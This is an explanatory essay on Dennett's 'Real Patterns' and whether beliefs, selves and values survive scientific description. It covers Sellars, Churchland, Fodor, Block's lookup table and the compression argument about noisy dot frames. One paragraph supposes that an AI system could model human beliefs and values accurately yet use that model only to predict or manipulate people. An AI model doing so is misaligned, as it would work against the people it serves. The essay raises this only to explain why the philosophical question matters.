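# Dennett's real patterns and whether beliefs, selves and values survive scientific description

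## Common-sense and scientific descriptions of people

People predict one another mostly by working out what the other person believes and wants. If a woman sees a brick flying toward her head, anyone watching can predict that she will duck. She believes the brick is about to hit her, does not want to be hurt, and believes that ducking will get her out of the way. Philosophers call this practice folk psychology. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Eliminative Materialism* gives as a typical rule that someone who desires a thing, and believes that the best way to get it is to act in a certain way, will tend to act that way unless something interferes.

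In principle, physics could give the same prediction. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) described tracing the photons from the brick to the eye, then the neurotransmitters (the chemicals that carry signals between nerve cells) from the optic nerve to the nerves that move the muscles. He thought the calculation would always be intractable. Even if somebody managed it, the result would cover only this brick and this woman. If she had her back turned and a friend shouted a warning, no light from the brick would reach her eye, and the physicist would have to start again with sound waves and a different nerve. The common-sense prediction would hardly change, because she would still believe that something was about to hit her.

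The physical calculation doesn't include beliefs, though, and a complete one would include everything that affects whether she ducks. So it is unclear what, if anything, the word "belief" refers to. Dennett answered that beliefs are real patterns, meaning objective regularities in what people do that let an observer describe and predict them far more briefly than a physical account could. As Gładziejewski (2025) points out in *Real patterns, the predictive mind, and the cognitive construction*, the idea extends naturally to much else that common sense takes to exist, including selves. Philosophers still dispute whether the idea works and how widely it applies.

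### The manifest image and the scientific image

The usual terms for this contrast come from *Philosophy and the Scientific Image of Man* (1962), by the American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars. His manifest image is the world as common sense describes it, with persons, animals, rivers and stones, and with colors on the surfaces of things. This picture can be sophisticated and careful, since people working within it can keep records, run statistics and correct mistakes. Litmus paper turning red in acid is a fact of the manifest image because anyone can see it happen. Sellars stipulates that the manifest image excludes postulating things nobody can perceive to explain what people do perceive. A chemist's explanation of the litmus paper by its molecular composition and the light it absorbs belongs instead to the scientific image, the world as scientific theory describes it using the things it postulates.

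To the theoretical physicist, a human being is "a swirl of physical particles, forces, and fields". Biochemists and physiologists have their own pictures, and Sellars admitted that "the" scientific image is an idealization, the single picture these sciences would give if somebody completed and combined them.

Sellars imagined an earlier framework in which every object was a kind of person, so that saying the wind blew down a house meant that the wind had decided to do so, or had acted from habit or without thinking. The manifest image developed as people stopped ascribing plans to the wind, then habits, and kept the full range of personal activity for themselves. On this account, the common-sense framework began with persons, and people arrived at the idea of stones and rivers as mere things by taking the personal features away. Since human beings are what they are partly because they think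 of themselves in terms of the manifest image, Sellars concluded that its falsity would threaten "man himself".

Beliefs, selves and values appear in the manifest image but not among the particles, forces and fields of the scientific image. This problem is more pressing because Sellars presented each image as a complete picture of human beings in the world, and gave primacy to the scientific one where they compete.

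He did not treat everything in the manifest image alike, however, and he saw no obstacle in principle to identifying thoughts with processes in the brain. He compared the way people describe thoughts to a chess game reported by telegraph. A reader can learn from the notation which moves the players made, but nothing about the size, shape or material of the pieces, because a bishop is whatever plays the bishop's role. If people likewise pick out thoughts by their role (what leads to them, what follows from them, which sentences express them), then neuroscientists are free to discover what fills that role.

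Sellars argued that to think of a creature as a person is to think of oneself and it as members of one community, bound by rights and duties, and to share the intentions that make up the community's standards. Doing this goes beyond describing the creature, so adding to the description cannot replace it. He concluded that the language of persons has to be joined to the scientific image and cannot be translated into it. Willem deVries argues in *Ontology and the Completeness of Sellars's Two Images* that if both images need the language of intentions, they are not independent of each other, and it becomes less clear what the primacy of the scientific image means. In any case, a successful defense of beliefs would not automatically defend values. Gładziejewski, who applies Dennett's idea to selves and ordinary objects, explicitly sets aside reasons and moral rules.

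### Higher levels and reduction

Philosophers often say that beliefs belong to a "higher level" than neurons or molecules. One description is higher-level than another if it groups together a great many states that the other distinguishes. Temperature is the standard example. A liter of air at room temperature contains roughly 25 sextillion molecules (2.5 × 10²²). A full mechanical description would give the position and velocity of every one of them, while a thermometer gives a single number. An enormous number of different molecular arrangements all count as air at 20 °C, and the differences among them don't matter to someone deciding whether to wear a coat.

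In this case physicists can also show how the levels connect. Treat the gas as *N* small particles bouncing around in a container and obeying Newton's laws. The pressure *P* that they exert on the walls, multiplied by the volume *V*, then comes out as

*PV* = (2/3) × *N* × *E*,

where *E* is the average energy the particles have from moving about. Experiments on dilute gases had already established a law with the same left-hand side,

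*PV* = *N* × *k* × *T*,

where *T* is the temperature measured from absolute zero and *k* is a fixed number, Boltzmann's constant. If both hold, then *E* = (3/2)*kT*. Temperature goes up exactly in step with the average energy of molecular motion, and it is tempting to say that this is simply what the temperature of a gas is.

A reduction is an explanation of this kind. In the model that the philosopher of science Ernest Nagel proposed in the mid-twentieth century, one theory reduces to another if its laws follow logically from the other theory's laws together with "bridge principles", statements that link the two vocabularies. Here the bridge principle equates temperature with average energy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Reduction* stresses that reduction in this sense normally leaves the reduced thing in existence. Heat, for example, still exists after it has been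 explained in terms of molecules.

Even the textbook reduction of gas temperature to average molecular energy has critics. Kuipers (1982), in *The Reduction of Phenomenological to Kinetic Thermostatics*, notes that the equation works equally well in either direction, so it does not by itself show which side is more basic, and that a bridge principle should arguably state an identity. Paul Needham goes further and denies that the reduction succeeds at all once the reducing theory has to include every condition that the derivation needs. Both critics question how temperature is related to molecular energy, but neither suggests that temperature is an illusion.

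Nobody has an equation linking beliefs to physical states. One reason is that a belief has no fixed effect on behavior. A person who believes it will rain takes an umbrella only if she also believes that umbrellas keep off rain and would rather stay dry. If either of those changes, the same belief goes with different behavior, so any bridge principle for one belief would have to include many others. Some philosophers who think human beings are wholly physical therefore deny that beliefs reduce. They hold that every particular case of believing is a physical event, but that the cases folk psychology groups together as "believing it will rain" need not form a category in any physical science.

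Something can fail to reduce to physics without being an extra thing added to the physical world. Sellars explained this using biochemistry. Calling the laws of biochemistry special cases of the laws of physics might mean that biochemistry needs no quantities that physics could not define. It might also mean that the laws for very complicated arrangements of particles can be derived in some simple way from the laws for a few particles. Somebody who holds that biochemical compounds are patterns of particles has to accept only the claim about quantities. Doing biochemistry could still be the only way to find the laws of the compounds. The same might hold of folk psychology. The brick-thrower's victim would then contain nothing but particles, but the only workable way to predict her behavior would still be to ask what she believes.

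### Realism, eliminativism, instrumentalism

Philosophers use "belief" for much more than creeds and convictions. In *Belief*, Mandelbaum and Ballarini (2025) define it as the attitude of regarding something as true, for instance that Trenton is the capital of New Jersey.

Realism, in its strong form, holds that a belief is an identifiable state inside the head. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) gives the example of Kai, who reads that garden snails are hermaphrodites and thinks no more about it. Some days later, Kai and a ten-year-old daughter are watching a video about mollusks when Kai remembers the fact and tells her. According to realists, Kai's brain stored a representation of the fact, and that representation helped to cause the remark. Most contemporary philosophers of mind accept most of this account. Jerry Fodor's version added that the stored representations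 are sentences in an inner language of thought. Realism is attractive because it explains why folk psychology works. But it also makes the truth of everyday remarks about belief depend on how brains store things, which the people making those remarks know nothing about.

Eliminativism is the view that the things a folk concept names do not exist and that a scientific successor should replace the concept. The usual precedent is demonic possession, which people once used to explain certain kinds of strange behavior. Nothing in modern accounts of schizophrenia or Tourette's syndrome resembles a malevolent spirit closely enough to be identified as a demon. By contrast, physicists revised nearly everything people had thought about light and then identified it with electromagnetic radiation. Eliminativists expect science to abandon belief as it abandoned demons. In the definition that opens his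 1981 paper, which Collapse's *Demons Get Out!* quotes, Paul Churchland predicted that a completed neuroscience would displace folk psychology instead of smoothly reducing it. Whether belief should be eliminated therefore depends largely on how wrong a theory can be about a thing and still be about it, and philosophers have no agreed measure of that. They mostly agree that elimination is possible. Dennett (1991), in *Two Contrasts*, remarked that he and his opponents all took folk psychology to be open to revision in principle, but differed about the odds.

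A milder proposal, also called eliminativism, is to keep the word "belief" out of science without denying that people have beliefs. On this view, "belief" is like "weed", which refers to real plants but is not a useful category for botanists because it depends on what gardeners dislike.

Instrumentalism is nearly the reverse of the proposal about weeds. Instrumentalists hold that, strictly speaking, there are no beliefs, but that people should keep talking about them because the talk is useful. The philosopher Peter Smith, whom Dennett quotes, compared this to treating the Earth and the Moon as point masses when calculating the gravitational attraction between them, which is false but good enough for many calculations. But astronomers can say what is actually true and why the simplification comes close to it. Instrumentalists must similarly explain, without mentioning beliefs, why false statements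 about what a woman believes so reliably predict that she will duck.

Dennett placed his own view, which he called "mild realism", between these positions. He had compared beliefs to centers of gravity, and he reported that Smith objected because centers of gravity are plainly useful fictions, while Fred Dretske objected because they are plainly real. Dennett held that belief talk describes a real pattern in what people do and are disposed to do. He did not think that each belief had to match a separate item in the brain.

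An imaginary case from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows the appeal of locating belief in behavior. An alien called Rudolfo settles in the United States and becomes a tax lawyer and a football fan. Nobody knows what is inside his head, but it seems natural to say he believes that a field goal is worth three points. A strong realist would have to withhold judgment until somebody had looked inside. However, the case relies on intuitions about an invented creature, and someone who already thinks beliefs are inner representations can reply that Rudolfo's behavior is merely good evidence that he has them.

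### Existence, representation and motivation

The argument that beliefs are real patterns is about what exists. It doesn't settle whether an observer has a use for tracking those things individually, or whether it cares about them. An example that Dennett borrowed from the philosopher of biology William Wimsatt helps separate these questions. An insect-eating bird tracks insects one at a time, while an anteater averages over an area with ants in it, so for the anteater "ant" works more like "soup" than like "cup". Individual ants exist even though the anteater has no use for them as individuals. The bird tracks individual insects in order to eat them, so tracking something individually doesn't imply caring about its welfare.

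Any folk concept raises three questions: whether the pattern it names exists, whether another kind of mind would represent that pattern, and whether that mind would act for the pattern's sake.

Even if beliefs exist, it remains open whether every mind would represent them. Dennett allowed that creatures with other senses or interests might readily perceive patterns that humans miss, patterns that "would be there all along". It must also be possible for other creatures to miss patterns that humans perceive. A mind that could follow the photons from the brick to the eye might need the concept of belief less than people do, but whether it would form the concept anyway is disputed.

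Representing a pattern does not determine what a mind will do about it. A skilled con artist understands the victim's beliefs and hopes more accurately than most of the victim's friends do, and uses that understanding to steal the victim's money. Sellars's account of persons gives a reason to expect this. He wrote that to think of someone as a person is "to rehearse an intention" rather than to classify or explain, and the con artist can classify and explain the victim without having that intention.

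People state what they want from an AI system in words such as "harm" and "consent". A system could not do what they meant if its model of the world contained nothing corresponding to those words, so it matters for artificial intelligence whether another kind of mind would represent human-level patterns. It also matters whether such a mind would act for the sake of what it represents, because an AI system might model human beliefs and values very accurately and use the model only to predict or manipulate people.

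## 1971–1987: the intentional stance and its first opponents

### Three ways to predict a chess computer

Dennett's defense of belief grew out of the practical question of how to predict what a complicated thing will do next. In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) imagined playing chess against a computer and trying to work out its next move.

One way to predict the machine's reply is to find out its exact physical state and apply the laws of nature. Dennett called this the physical stance. It assumes nothing about what the machine is for. In principle, the player could trace the energy of each keystroke through the circuits until the machine typed its reply, but a computer has far too many physical variables for anyone to do this. People mostly take the physical stance when something has gone wrong in an obvious way. For example, someone who knows no electronics can predict that an unplugged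 computer won't answer.

If the player has a copy of the program, she can predict the machine's moves by working through the instructions, ignoring what the machine is made of. This is the design stance, and it saves effort by assuming that every part works. If a part burns out, the prediction fails, and only someone examining the machine's physical state could have predicted the failure. The design stance also takes more work as programs grow, and Dennett thought the best chess programs of 1971 were already too complex for their own designers to predict this way.

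In the intentional stance, the player asks what the machine's best move would be. She assumes that the machine works as designed and that the design is optimal. She credits it with goals (checkmate, winning pieces), constraints (the rules), and information about the position and perhaps about her own weaknesses. Then she works out the most rational move and expects the machine to make it.

She can predict the machine's moves this way without knowing anything about circuits or code, but the method can go wrong in many ways. She may be mistaken about the machine's goals or information. Several moves may be equally good, or she may be too weak a player to find the best one. A flaw in the program will also make her prediction wrong, and she cannot foresee it while she assumes that the design is optimal. Dennett saw nothing right or wrong in choosing one stance over another. The same person can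 take the intentional stance as the computer's opponent, the design stance when improving the program and the physical stance when repairing the machine.

Dennett used natural selection to justify assuming that animals are well designed. If a mouse sees a cat beside one hole and cheese beside another, anyone can predict that it will go for the cheese, without knowing how it was trained. When such a prediction fails, people first suppose that the animal missed something or wanted something else. They give up on its rationality only after repeated failures, and by then they are looking for quirks of its design.

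Dennett did not think this amounted to a psychology. He was willing to bet that more than nine hundred out of a thousand American mathematicians would say thirty-five if asked for seven times five. The bet would be nearly as safe with any Martians who could hold a conversation, so winning it would reveal nothing about how a human brain multiplies. A theorist who speaks of "messages" in the brain assumes something intelligent enough to read them. Dennett called this a loan of intelligence, which the theorist has to repay by explaining that reader in terms of simpler mechanisms.

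### What it takes to be a true believer

Ten years later, in *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) set out the intentional stance as a procedure. Someone using it first decides to treat the system as a rational agent. They work out which beliefs it ought to have, given its place in the world and its purpose, and then which desires it ought to have. Finally, they predict that it will act to further its goals in light of its beliefs.

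Dennett gave some rules for deciding which beliefs a system ought to have. The main one is to attribute all the truths that bear on the system's interests and that its experience has made available. Someone who has spent an hour in a room will know where the door is, but probably not the ratio of people wearing glasses to people wearing trousers. The rule attributes slightly too many beliefs to people, because they forget things, and it leaves out their false beliefs, which Dennett traced back to true ones. A man who wrongly believes there is a snake on the barstool may be right that he is in a bar, that the stool is less than a yard away and that he seems to see a snake. Dennett guessed that the main rule would miss fewer than one in ten of a person's beliefs, though he doubted that anybody could count them.

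The list of desires to attribute starts with things like survival, food, comfort and the absence of pain, then adds whatever the system believes will help it get them. Language lets us attribute much more specific desires. Nobody could work out that a diner wants a two-egg mushroom omelet and a half bottle of chilled white Burgundy without hearing the order. But Dennett warned that language also makes desires look more exact than they are. For example, a waiter who answered a request for baked beans with "How many?" would force the customer to invent a preference about the number.

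Such predictions are coarse but can reach surprisingly far. Suppose the US secretary of state announced that he was a paid agent of the KGB. Almost anyone could predict that the president would consult the cabinet and relieve him of his duties, reporters would write about it, and readers would write to the editors. Dennett argued that no practical extension of physics or biology could predict this chain of events under any description.

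He then made the much stronger claim that being a true believer is nothing more than being a system whose behavior can be reliably predicted with the intentional strategy. On his view, such a system has a particular belief if and only if the most predictive interpretation of its behavior includes that belief.

If everything whose behavior can be predicted from the intentional stance has beliefs, far too many things seem to qualify. Dennett's example was the lectern in front of him. Suppose it believes that it stands at the center of the civilized world and wants above all to stay there. Someone taking the intentional stance would then correctly predict that it will stay put. Dennett ruled the lectern out because the stance adds no predictive power in this case. Everybody already knew that the lectern would not move, and he had chosen its beliefs and desires to fit. With people, he argued,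 the stance gives predictive power that nobody can get in any other way. But whether there is another way depends on who is predicting. An engineer can predict what a thermostat will do without mentioning beliefs, and a cleverer observer might do the same with people.

### Nozick's Martians

Dennett credited the American philosopher Robert Nozick with an objection about imaginary Martians who understand human beings as easily as an engineer understands a thermostat. The Martians see clouds of subatomic particles where people see brokers and bids, and they can calculate the Dow Jones closing average days in advance. They never need to treat anybody as having beliefs. If having beliefs consists in being predictable from the intentional stance, then people seem to be believers only for observers with limited brains.

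Dennett replied that these Martians would be missing something objective. When a stockbroker telephones an order for 500 shares of General Motors, the Martians can predict every movement of his fingers and vocal cords. But countless other movements, by countless other people, would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. Dennett said that anyone who doesn't see that these movements are interchangeable has failed to see a real pattern in the world.

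The example is good evidence that the pattern exists. The order would still have gone through if the broker had dialed with his other hand, and that is a fact about the market whoever is watching. This also gives a better reason for ruling out the lectern, one that doesn't depend on what the observer already knows. If someone pushed the lectern into the corridor, it would stay there, whereas an agent that wanted above all to be at the center of the world would try to get back.

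But the example doesn't show that the Martians need the pattern. If they wanted to know what would have happened with the other hand, they could calculate that case as well, and then the next one. They would still lack a short statement covering all the cases, but it isn't obvious why that should matter to a being that can calculate without limit.

Dennett used an imagined contest to argue that the intentional stance matters. A Martian and an Earthling both watch Mrs. Gardner answer the telephone in her kitchen. She asks whether the caller is coming home within the hour and bringing the boss to dinner, and tells him to pick up a bottle of wine. The Earthling predicts that a car will soon stop in the drive and that two people will get out, one of them carrying a bottle. The Martian reaches the same prediction by calculating an enormous number of physical interactions, including the braking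 that prevents a collision five miles away. Dennett said the Earthling's success would look like magic to a Martian without the intentional stance.

When Dennett gave the paper in Oxford, an audience member objected that the Martian could have calculated the Earthling's behavior too, so the prediction would not surprise him. Dennett agreed, but said the Martian would still be baffled that the Earthling, to him a piece of machinery, had produced a true sentence with almost none of the information the Martian had needed. This answer assumes that the Martian wants a general explanation; a Martian who cared only about getting each prediction right would have no use for one. Physics can trace both the sounds in the kitchen and the car's arrival on any one evening to events in the husband's brain. But to explain why the Earthling's method keeps working with different families and different roads,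 the Martian would have to find what those evenings have in common. The obvious candidate is that somebody said what he intended to do and then did it.

Dennett also admitted that the story has a flaw, because a Martian who competes with an Earthling is already treating the Earthling as having beliefs and wanting to win. He concluded that the Martians might fail to recognize people as intentional systems but could not lack the concept, because beings that observe, theorize, predict and communicate must view themselves that way. In a footnote he considered entities that had no use for these activities, and said he could not see why anyone would call them intelligent. This settles part of the question by definition. A system that calculated the paths of particles and never communicated with anything would fall outside the argument, whatever people called it.

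Physicists at Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois have been in a position a little like the Martians'. Snezhko and Aranson floated tiny nickel spheres on water and applied an alternating magnetic field. The spheres formed snakelike chains that swam about, picked up loose spheres and went faster as they grew. Aranson joked that one of them had a very bad temper. Beim Graben (2018) points out in *Contextual emergence of intentionality* that established physical laws fully account for these objects, yet it remains tempting to describe them as hungry predators. So knowing the physics doesn't prevent people from taking the intentional stance, even when they could do without it, as these physicists could. But few people would say that the chains really were hungry. Beim Graben treats predictability from the intentional stance as necessary for being a true believer but not sufficient, whereas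 Dennett claimed it was sufficient.

### Churchland's case for elimination

In *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*, Churchland (1981) also imagined a Martian, one who is justified in ascribing beliefs to human beings because the hypothesis explains what they do. ("Propositional attitudes" are states such as believing, hoping or fearing that something is the case.) For Churchland, folk psychology is a theory like any other, and so could turn out to be false. Its laws relate mental states through the propositions they contain, much as physical laws relate masses and forces through numbers. One such law is that someone who fears that a thing is so will want it not to be so.

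He gave three reasons for thinking that this one might be. The first is that folk psychology explains almost nothing about mental illness, sleep, memory, differences in intelligence, or how anyone catches a fly ball on the run. Dennett could grant most of this, since he had already said that the intentional stance takes intelligence for granted, and failing to explain sleep is no great failing in a theory of action. Learning is a harder case. Folk psychology treats learning as acquiring and storing beliefs, but infants must first learn how to form and handle beliefs, and they can't do that by acquiring and storing beliefs.

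Churchland's second reason was that folk psychology had stagnated. Sellars had described people gradually ceasing to treat the wind as a person. Churchland saw this as a retreat, which over two or three thousand years had left folk psychology explaining only human beings and the higher animals. Even there, he wrote, people do negligibly better than Sophocles did. A perfect theory would not need to change, but he thought folk psychology was clearly far from perfect. The claim of stagnation looks overstated, because Dennett had counted game theory and economics as intentional theories and both are recent, though neither has much improved people's everyday understanding of one another.

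The third reason, which Churchland considered the most damaging, is that folk psychology does not fit with the rest of science. Particle physics, chemistry, evolutionary theory and neuroscience are growing into one connected account of human beings. Belief and desire have no place in that account and no apparent way of being reduced to it. Churchland compared them to the concepts of alchemy as modern chemistry was taking shape. He said that the three reasons together make folk psychology a serious candidate for elimination, but do not yet justify a stronger conclusion.

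Defenders of belief often answer the third premise by saying that mental states are abstract, like the pieces in Sellars's telegraphed chess game, so nobody should expect to find them in neuroscience. Churchland parodied this reply using alchemy. Alchemists held that a spirit called mercury made metals shiny and easy to melt. An alchemist faced with modern chemistry could have claimed that "being ensouled by mercury" was really an abstract state, defined as the tendency to reflect light, melt when heated and so on. This defense would be as good as the one for belief, and it would have protected a terrible theory.

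The parody works against anyone who relies on abstractness alone, but Dennett also relied on success in prediction, where the comparison is weaker. By Churchland's own account, the alchemists owed what control they had to practical lore, and their theory mostly came after it. Mrs. Gardner's telephone call allows a correct prediction from almost no information because of what she and her husband believe and want. Churchland suggested that selective application and forced interpretation might account for much of folk psychology's success, but he did not show that they do.

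Another of Dennett's defenses was that belief is partly a matter of norms. If the members of some population of poor chess players each made three illegal moves per game without noticing, he said, it would be silly to conclude that their version of chess has a rule allowing three illegal moves. Likewise, people's lapses in reasoning don't refute the standard by which others interpret them. Churchland answered that laws resting on logical relations are no more normative than a gas law resting on arithmetical ones, and that people merely happen to value most of the patterns folk psychology describes. He added that folk psychology's standard of rationality is rather low, so people's failure to meet it can't explain away most of the theory's shortcomings.

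Churchland imagined neuroscientists discovering that the real states of the brain are like solid shapes in four or five dimensions, and that a sincerely asserted sentence is a one-dimensional projection of such a shape, like a shadow. The sentence would carry significant information about the brain but leave most of it out. Churchland would say this eliminated beliefs, because the brain would contain no law-governed states of the kind folk psychology describes. But if people could use these sentences to predict one another reliably, they would meet Dennett's condition for having beliefs. The two men could therefore agree on every detail of the neuroscience and still disagree about whether beliefs exist. Dennett replied directly to Churchland in 1991, when he explained more precisely what makes a pattern real.

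### Fodor and the language of thought

Fodor agreed with Churchland that the reality of beliefs depends on what is inside the head, but expected beliefs to turn out to be real. According to his language-of-thought hypothesis, each belief that helps to predict a person's behavior has a separate working state in the brain, with parts that correspond to the words of a sentence. The belief that there is milk in the fridge would contain a part for milk and a part for the fridge, and the brain could reuse these parts in other beliefs. When the person draws a conclusion, one of these states causes another by a physical process that follows the logic of the inference.

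Dennett thought some loose version of this would probably prove correct, and gave what he considered the best simple argument for it. A small increase in what a system has to do can multiply the machinery it needs, which engineers call combinatorial explosion. The brain is finite, yet people can learn new words and theories almost without limit, so it must build its representations out of reusable parts. Human language is the only known system that works this way. Dennett said the argument amounts to asking what else it could be.

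Dennett did not think that beliefs depended on whether the brain contains sentence-like structures. The regularities that people use to predict each other are one real pattern, and he considered it confirmed beyond doubt. Sentence-like structures in the brain would be a second real pattern that produced the first and had roughly the same shape, so someone could doubt that they exist without doubting the first pattern. He also noted that every language-of-thought model proposed by then had itself run into combinatorial explosion.

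This protects beliefs from discoveries in neuroscience, but it gives up the realist's explanation of why folk psychology works. Dennett could only say that evolution had designed people to believe and want roughly what they ought to. He called this answer true but "strikingly uninformative", and said that nobody yet knew how the machinery worked.

### The charge of "as if"

Dennett's critics suspected that he didn't really believe in beliefs, and his own writing gave them reasons. In 1971 he wrote that some physical systems are so complex and so organized that people find it necessary to treat them "as if" they had beliefs and desires. He said it made no difference whether one called these states beliefs or "Intentional whatnots", because the predictions were the same. In 1987 he described what he took to be an emerging consensus among philosophers who, like him, tied belief to interpretation.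 Fodor and Lepore, in *Is Intentional Ascription Intrinsically Normative?*, quote him as saying that on this view "strictly speaking, ontologically speaking, there are no such things as beliefs", although talk of them is practically indispensable.

In between, *True Believers* gave a more realist answer. Anyone is free to take the intentional stance or not, but how well it would work is an objective fact. When someone is deceiving himself, two interpretations may work equally well. According to Dennett, there is then no further fact about what the person believes, and that too is objective.

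Dennett also saw no sharp line between systems that really have beliefs and systems that people merely treat as if they did. He illustrated this with a thermostat that gradually becomes more complex. At first, its "belief" that the room is too cold is hardly about temperature, since someone could connect the same device to a water tank and use it to control the water level. Suppose it then gains an eye that can spot shivering people, some facts about winters in Winnipeg, and the job of buying fuel from the cheapest reliable dealer. Each addition leaves fewer other jobs that the same device could do, until it would be perverse to say that its states were about anything except heat and that room.

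This explains fairly well why a person's beliefs are richer than a thermostat's, but it is less helpful on whether a thermostat has beliefs at all. Dennett applied the stance to clams, to apple trees that are "cautious" about concluding that spring has come, and even to lightning that gets "tricked" into taking a worse path to the ground. He conceded that some of these uses were metaphors or outright frauds. If the stance works a little for all of them, then his definition depends mostly on the word "reliably", and he never said how reliable the stance's predictions must be.

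### Block's lookup table

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued against the idea behind the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Many people had concluded that a machine able to respond sensibly to anything the judge might type would have to be intelligent. Block described a machine that would pass any such test and, in his view, would have no mind at all.

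Block imagined a team of programmers who write out every conversation that could be typed in an hour and in which one side always responds sensibly. To keep the answers consistent, they ask themselves what Block's Aunt Bertha would say. When a judge types a sentence, a machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one and types the next line. After the judge's second sentence, it searches for conversations that begin with all three lines so far, and it continues this way until the hour is up. The machine would do as well as Aunt Bertha, but Block said it would have "the intelligence of a toaster" and that any wit it displayed would belong to the programmers. He concluded that whether behavior is intelligent depends partly on how the system produces it.

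No one could build such a machine. Block worked from an estimate that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words, and supposed that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. An hour's conversation might run to a hundred sentences, which gives

(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰

possible conversations, far more than there are particles in the universe. The computer scientist Stuart Shieber defends the Turing test on related grounds in *in support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), where he points to his argument that no memorizing machine could ever pass. Block replied that he needed the machine only to be logically possible, because he was attacking a claim about what intelligence is.

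Dennett commented on an early version of the paper at a conference in 1978. According to Block, he proposed amending the definition of intelligence to the ability to respond sensibly by some method that averts combinatorial explosion, which would exclude the table. Block answered that this gives up the main point, since the definition now mentions what goes on inside. He also found the word "averts" ambiguous. If it means delaying the explosion for long enough, a trimmed-down table might qualify. If it means avoiding the explosion altogether, human beings might not qualify, because their brains may only delay it.

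*True Believers* has the same difficulty. Dennett argued there that his criterion, though it looks shallow, severely constrains what is inside a genuine believer, because nothing with simple insides could behave so flexibly. This is very plausible for machines that someone could actually build. But it makes complex insides a consequence of the behavior, and Block's table is a case, though only a logically possible one, of the behavior without the complex insides. Dennett must therefore either grant that the table believes whatever Aunt Bertha would or accept that there is more to believing than being predictable. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply to Block, tries to escape this choice by arguing that the table's linguistic behavior, not its inner processing, shows its lack of intelligence.

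Block had a second machine that is harder to dismiss as too big. It starts with the position, velocity and charge of every particle in someone's body, calculates how the particles will move, and uses the result to control a robot that behaves exactly as the person would. Running it for a year might take no more equipment than running it for an hour, because it would keep solving the same equations. Dennett's amendment might therefore not rule it out. Block thought this machine would not be intelligent either, though he admitted he had only sketched an argument. Nozick's Martians do much the same calculation whenever they predict a person. If they used it to control a robot, Dennett's criterion would count the robot as a believer, while Block would say it was only computing what a believer would do.

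## 1991: the argument of "Real Patterns"

### Centers of gravity and lost socks

A center of gravity is a mathematical point, and nobody can find one by taking an object apart. A ring's center of gravity, for example, lies in the empty space in the middle. Dennett had long compared beliefs to centers of gravity, so he began by considering what it takes for such a point to be real. It is easy to invent new points, such as his "lost sock center", the center of the smallest sphere that would enclose every sock he had ever lost. Its definition is as exact as that of any center of gravity, and if abstract points exist at all, it exists too.

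Dennett left open whether abstract objects exist and focused on why some of them are useful. An engineer who knows a loaded truck's center of gravity can work out whether the truck will tip over on a bend without adding up the forces on every crate. Nobody can work out anything from Dennett's "lost sock center", the center of the smallest sphere enclosing all the socks he has ever lost. He suggested that people who call centers of gravity real mean roughly that they are good abstract objects in this sense, and he argued that beliefs are too.

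Dennett's stated aim was to show that an intermediate position on beliefs is "quite possibly right", because a parallel position is demonstrably right about some simpler things, namely arrays of dots and a toy universe of cells.

### Bar code

Dennett printed six pictures, which he called frames, each with ten rows of ninety dots. In every row, a program alternated ten black dots with ten white ones, starting with black, so that each frame showed five black squares separated by white gaps. He called this pattern "bar code". The program also changed some of the dots at random, more in some frames than in others.

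Suppose someone has to send one of these frames to a friend. The simplest method is to send one bit for each dot, in order, marking it black or white. This bit map takes 900 bits and works for every possible frame, even one with no pattern. Dennett borrows the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's definition of randomness, by which a series is random if no shorter description will reproduce it exactly. Conversely, Dennett counts a pattern in some data as real if some description of the data is shorter than the bit map, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

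Frame D, the cleanest, is easy to describe compactly. The sender states the pattern and then lists the dots that break it. Identifying one dot among 900 takes about ten bits (2¹⁰ is 1,024), and at 1% noise about nine dots break the pattern, so the list takes about 90 bits.

This method soon stops working, though. In the reprint in Bedau and Humphreys's anthology *Emergence* (2008), the noise ratios are 25% for frame A, 10% for B, 25% for C, 1% for D, 33% for E and 50% for F. Frame B therefore has about ninety exceptions, and listing them takes 900 bits, as many as the bit map. For frame A the list would take 2,250 bits. Dennett nevertheless treated bar code as present in every frame except F, where he said the description would be only trivially longer than the bit map, so he can't have been counting the bits in a plain list.

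He can be right only if a better code exists, and one does. If the sender and receiver both know the noise rate, they can use short codes for likely events and longer codes for unlikely ones. The best possible length for an event with probability *p* is log₂(1/*p*) bits. At 25% noise, a dot that breaks the pattern costs 2 bits and a dot that follows it costs about 0.415. (Nobody can send 0.415 of a bit, so the sender has to encode many dots together.) Frame A then needs

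225 × 2 + 675 × 0.415 ≈ 730 bits

for its exceptions. In general the cost is

900 × [*p* log₂(1/*p*) + (1 − *p*) log₂(1/(1 − *p*))],

where *p* is the noise rate.

| Frame | Noise | Exceptions (about) | Bits to list them | Bits in an ideal code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 1% | 9 | 90 | 73 |
| B | 10% | 90 | 900 | 422 |
| A and C | 25% | 225 | 2,250 | 730 |
| E | 33% | 297 | 2,970 | 823 |
| F | 50% | 450 | 4,500 | 900 |

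In frames A to D this leaves plenty of room to state the pattern. In frame E it leaves 77 bits, which is enough for a few small numbers, such as the width of the stripes and the noise rate, if the receiver already knows that the numbers describe stripes. It is far too little to spell out an English sentence letter by letter. In frame F, bar code saves nothing, because knowing that a dot has an even chance of breaking the pattern doesn't help the receiver guess its color.

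The total number of bits, for the pattern plus its exceptions, is the two-part description length. Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, writes it as *L*(*H*) + *L*(*D*|*H*), where *L*(*H*) is the number of bits needed to state a hypothesis and *L*(*D*|*H*) is the number needed to state the data with its help. Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, uses this notation to put Dennett's condition in one line:

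*L*(*H*) + *L*(*D*|*H*) < *L*(*D*),

where *L*(*D*) is the length of the plain listing. *On Kolmogorov Structure Functions* (2024) treats the second term as the noise in the data given the model. So what counts as noise depends on the pattern someone is using, and one person's noise may contain another person's pattern.

Reducing one of the two terms tends to increase the other. Suppose a physicist drops a ball from several heights and makes a table of the heights and the times it took to land. A formula based on Newton's law is short but leaves small errors to record. She could eliminate the errors by fitting a curve through every point, but the formula for that curve would contain about as many numbers as the table.

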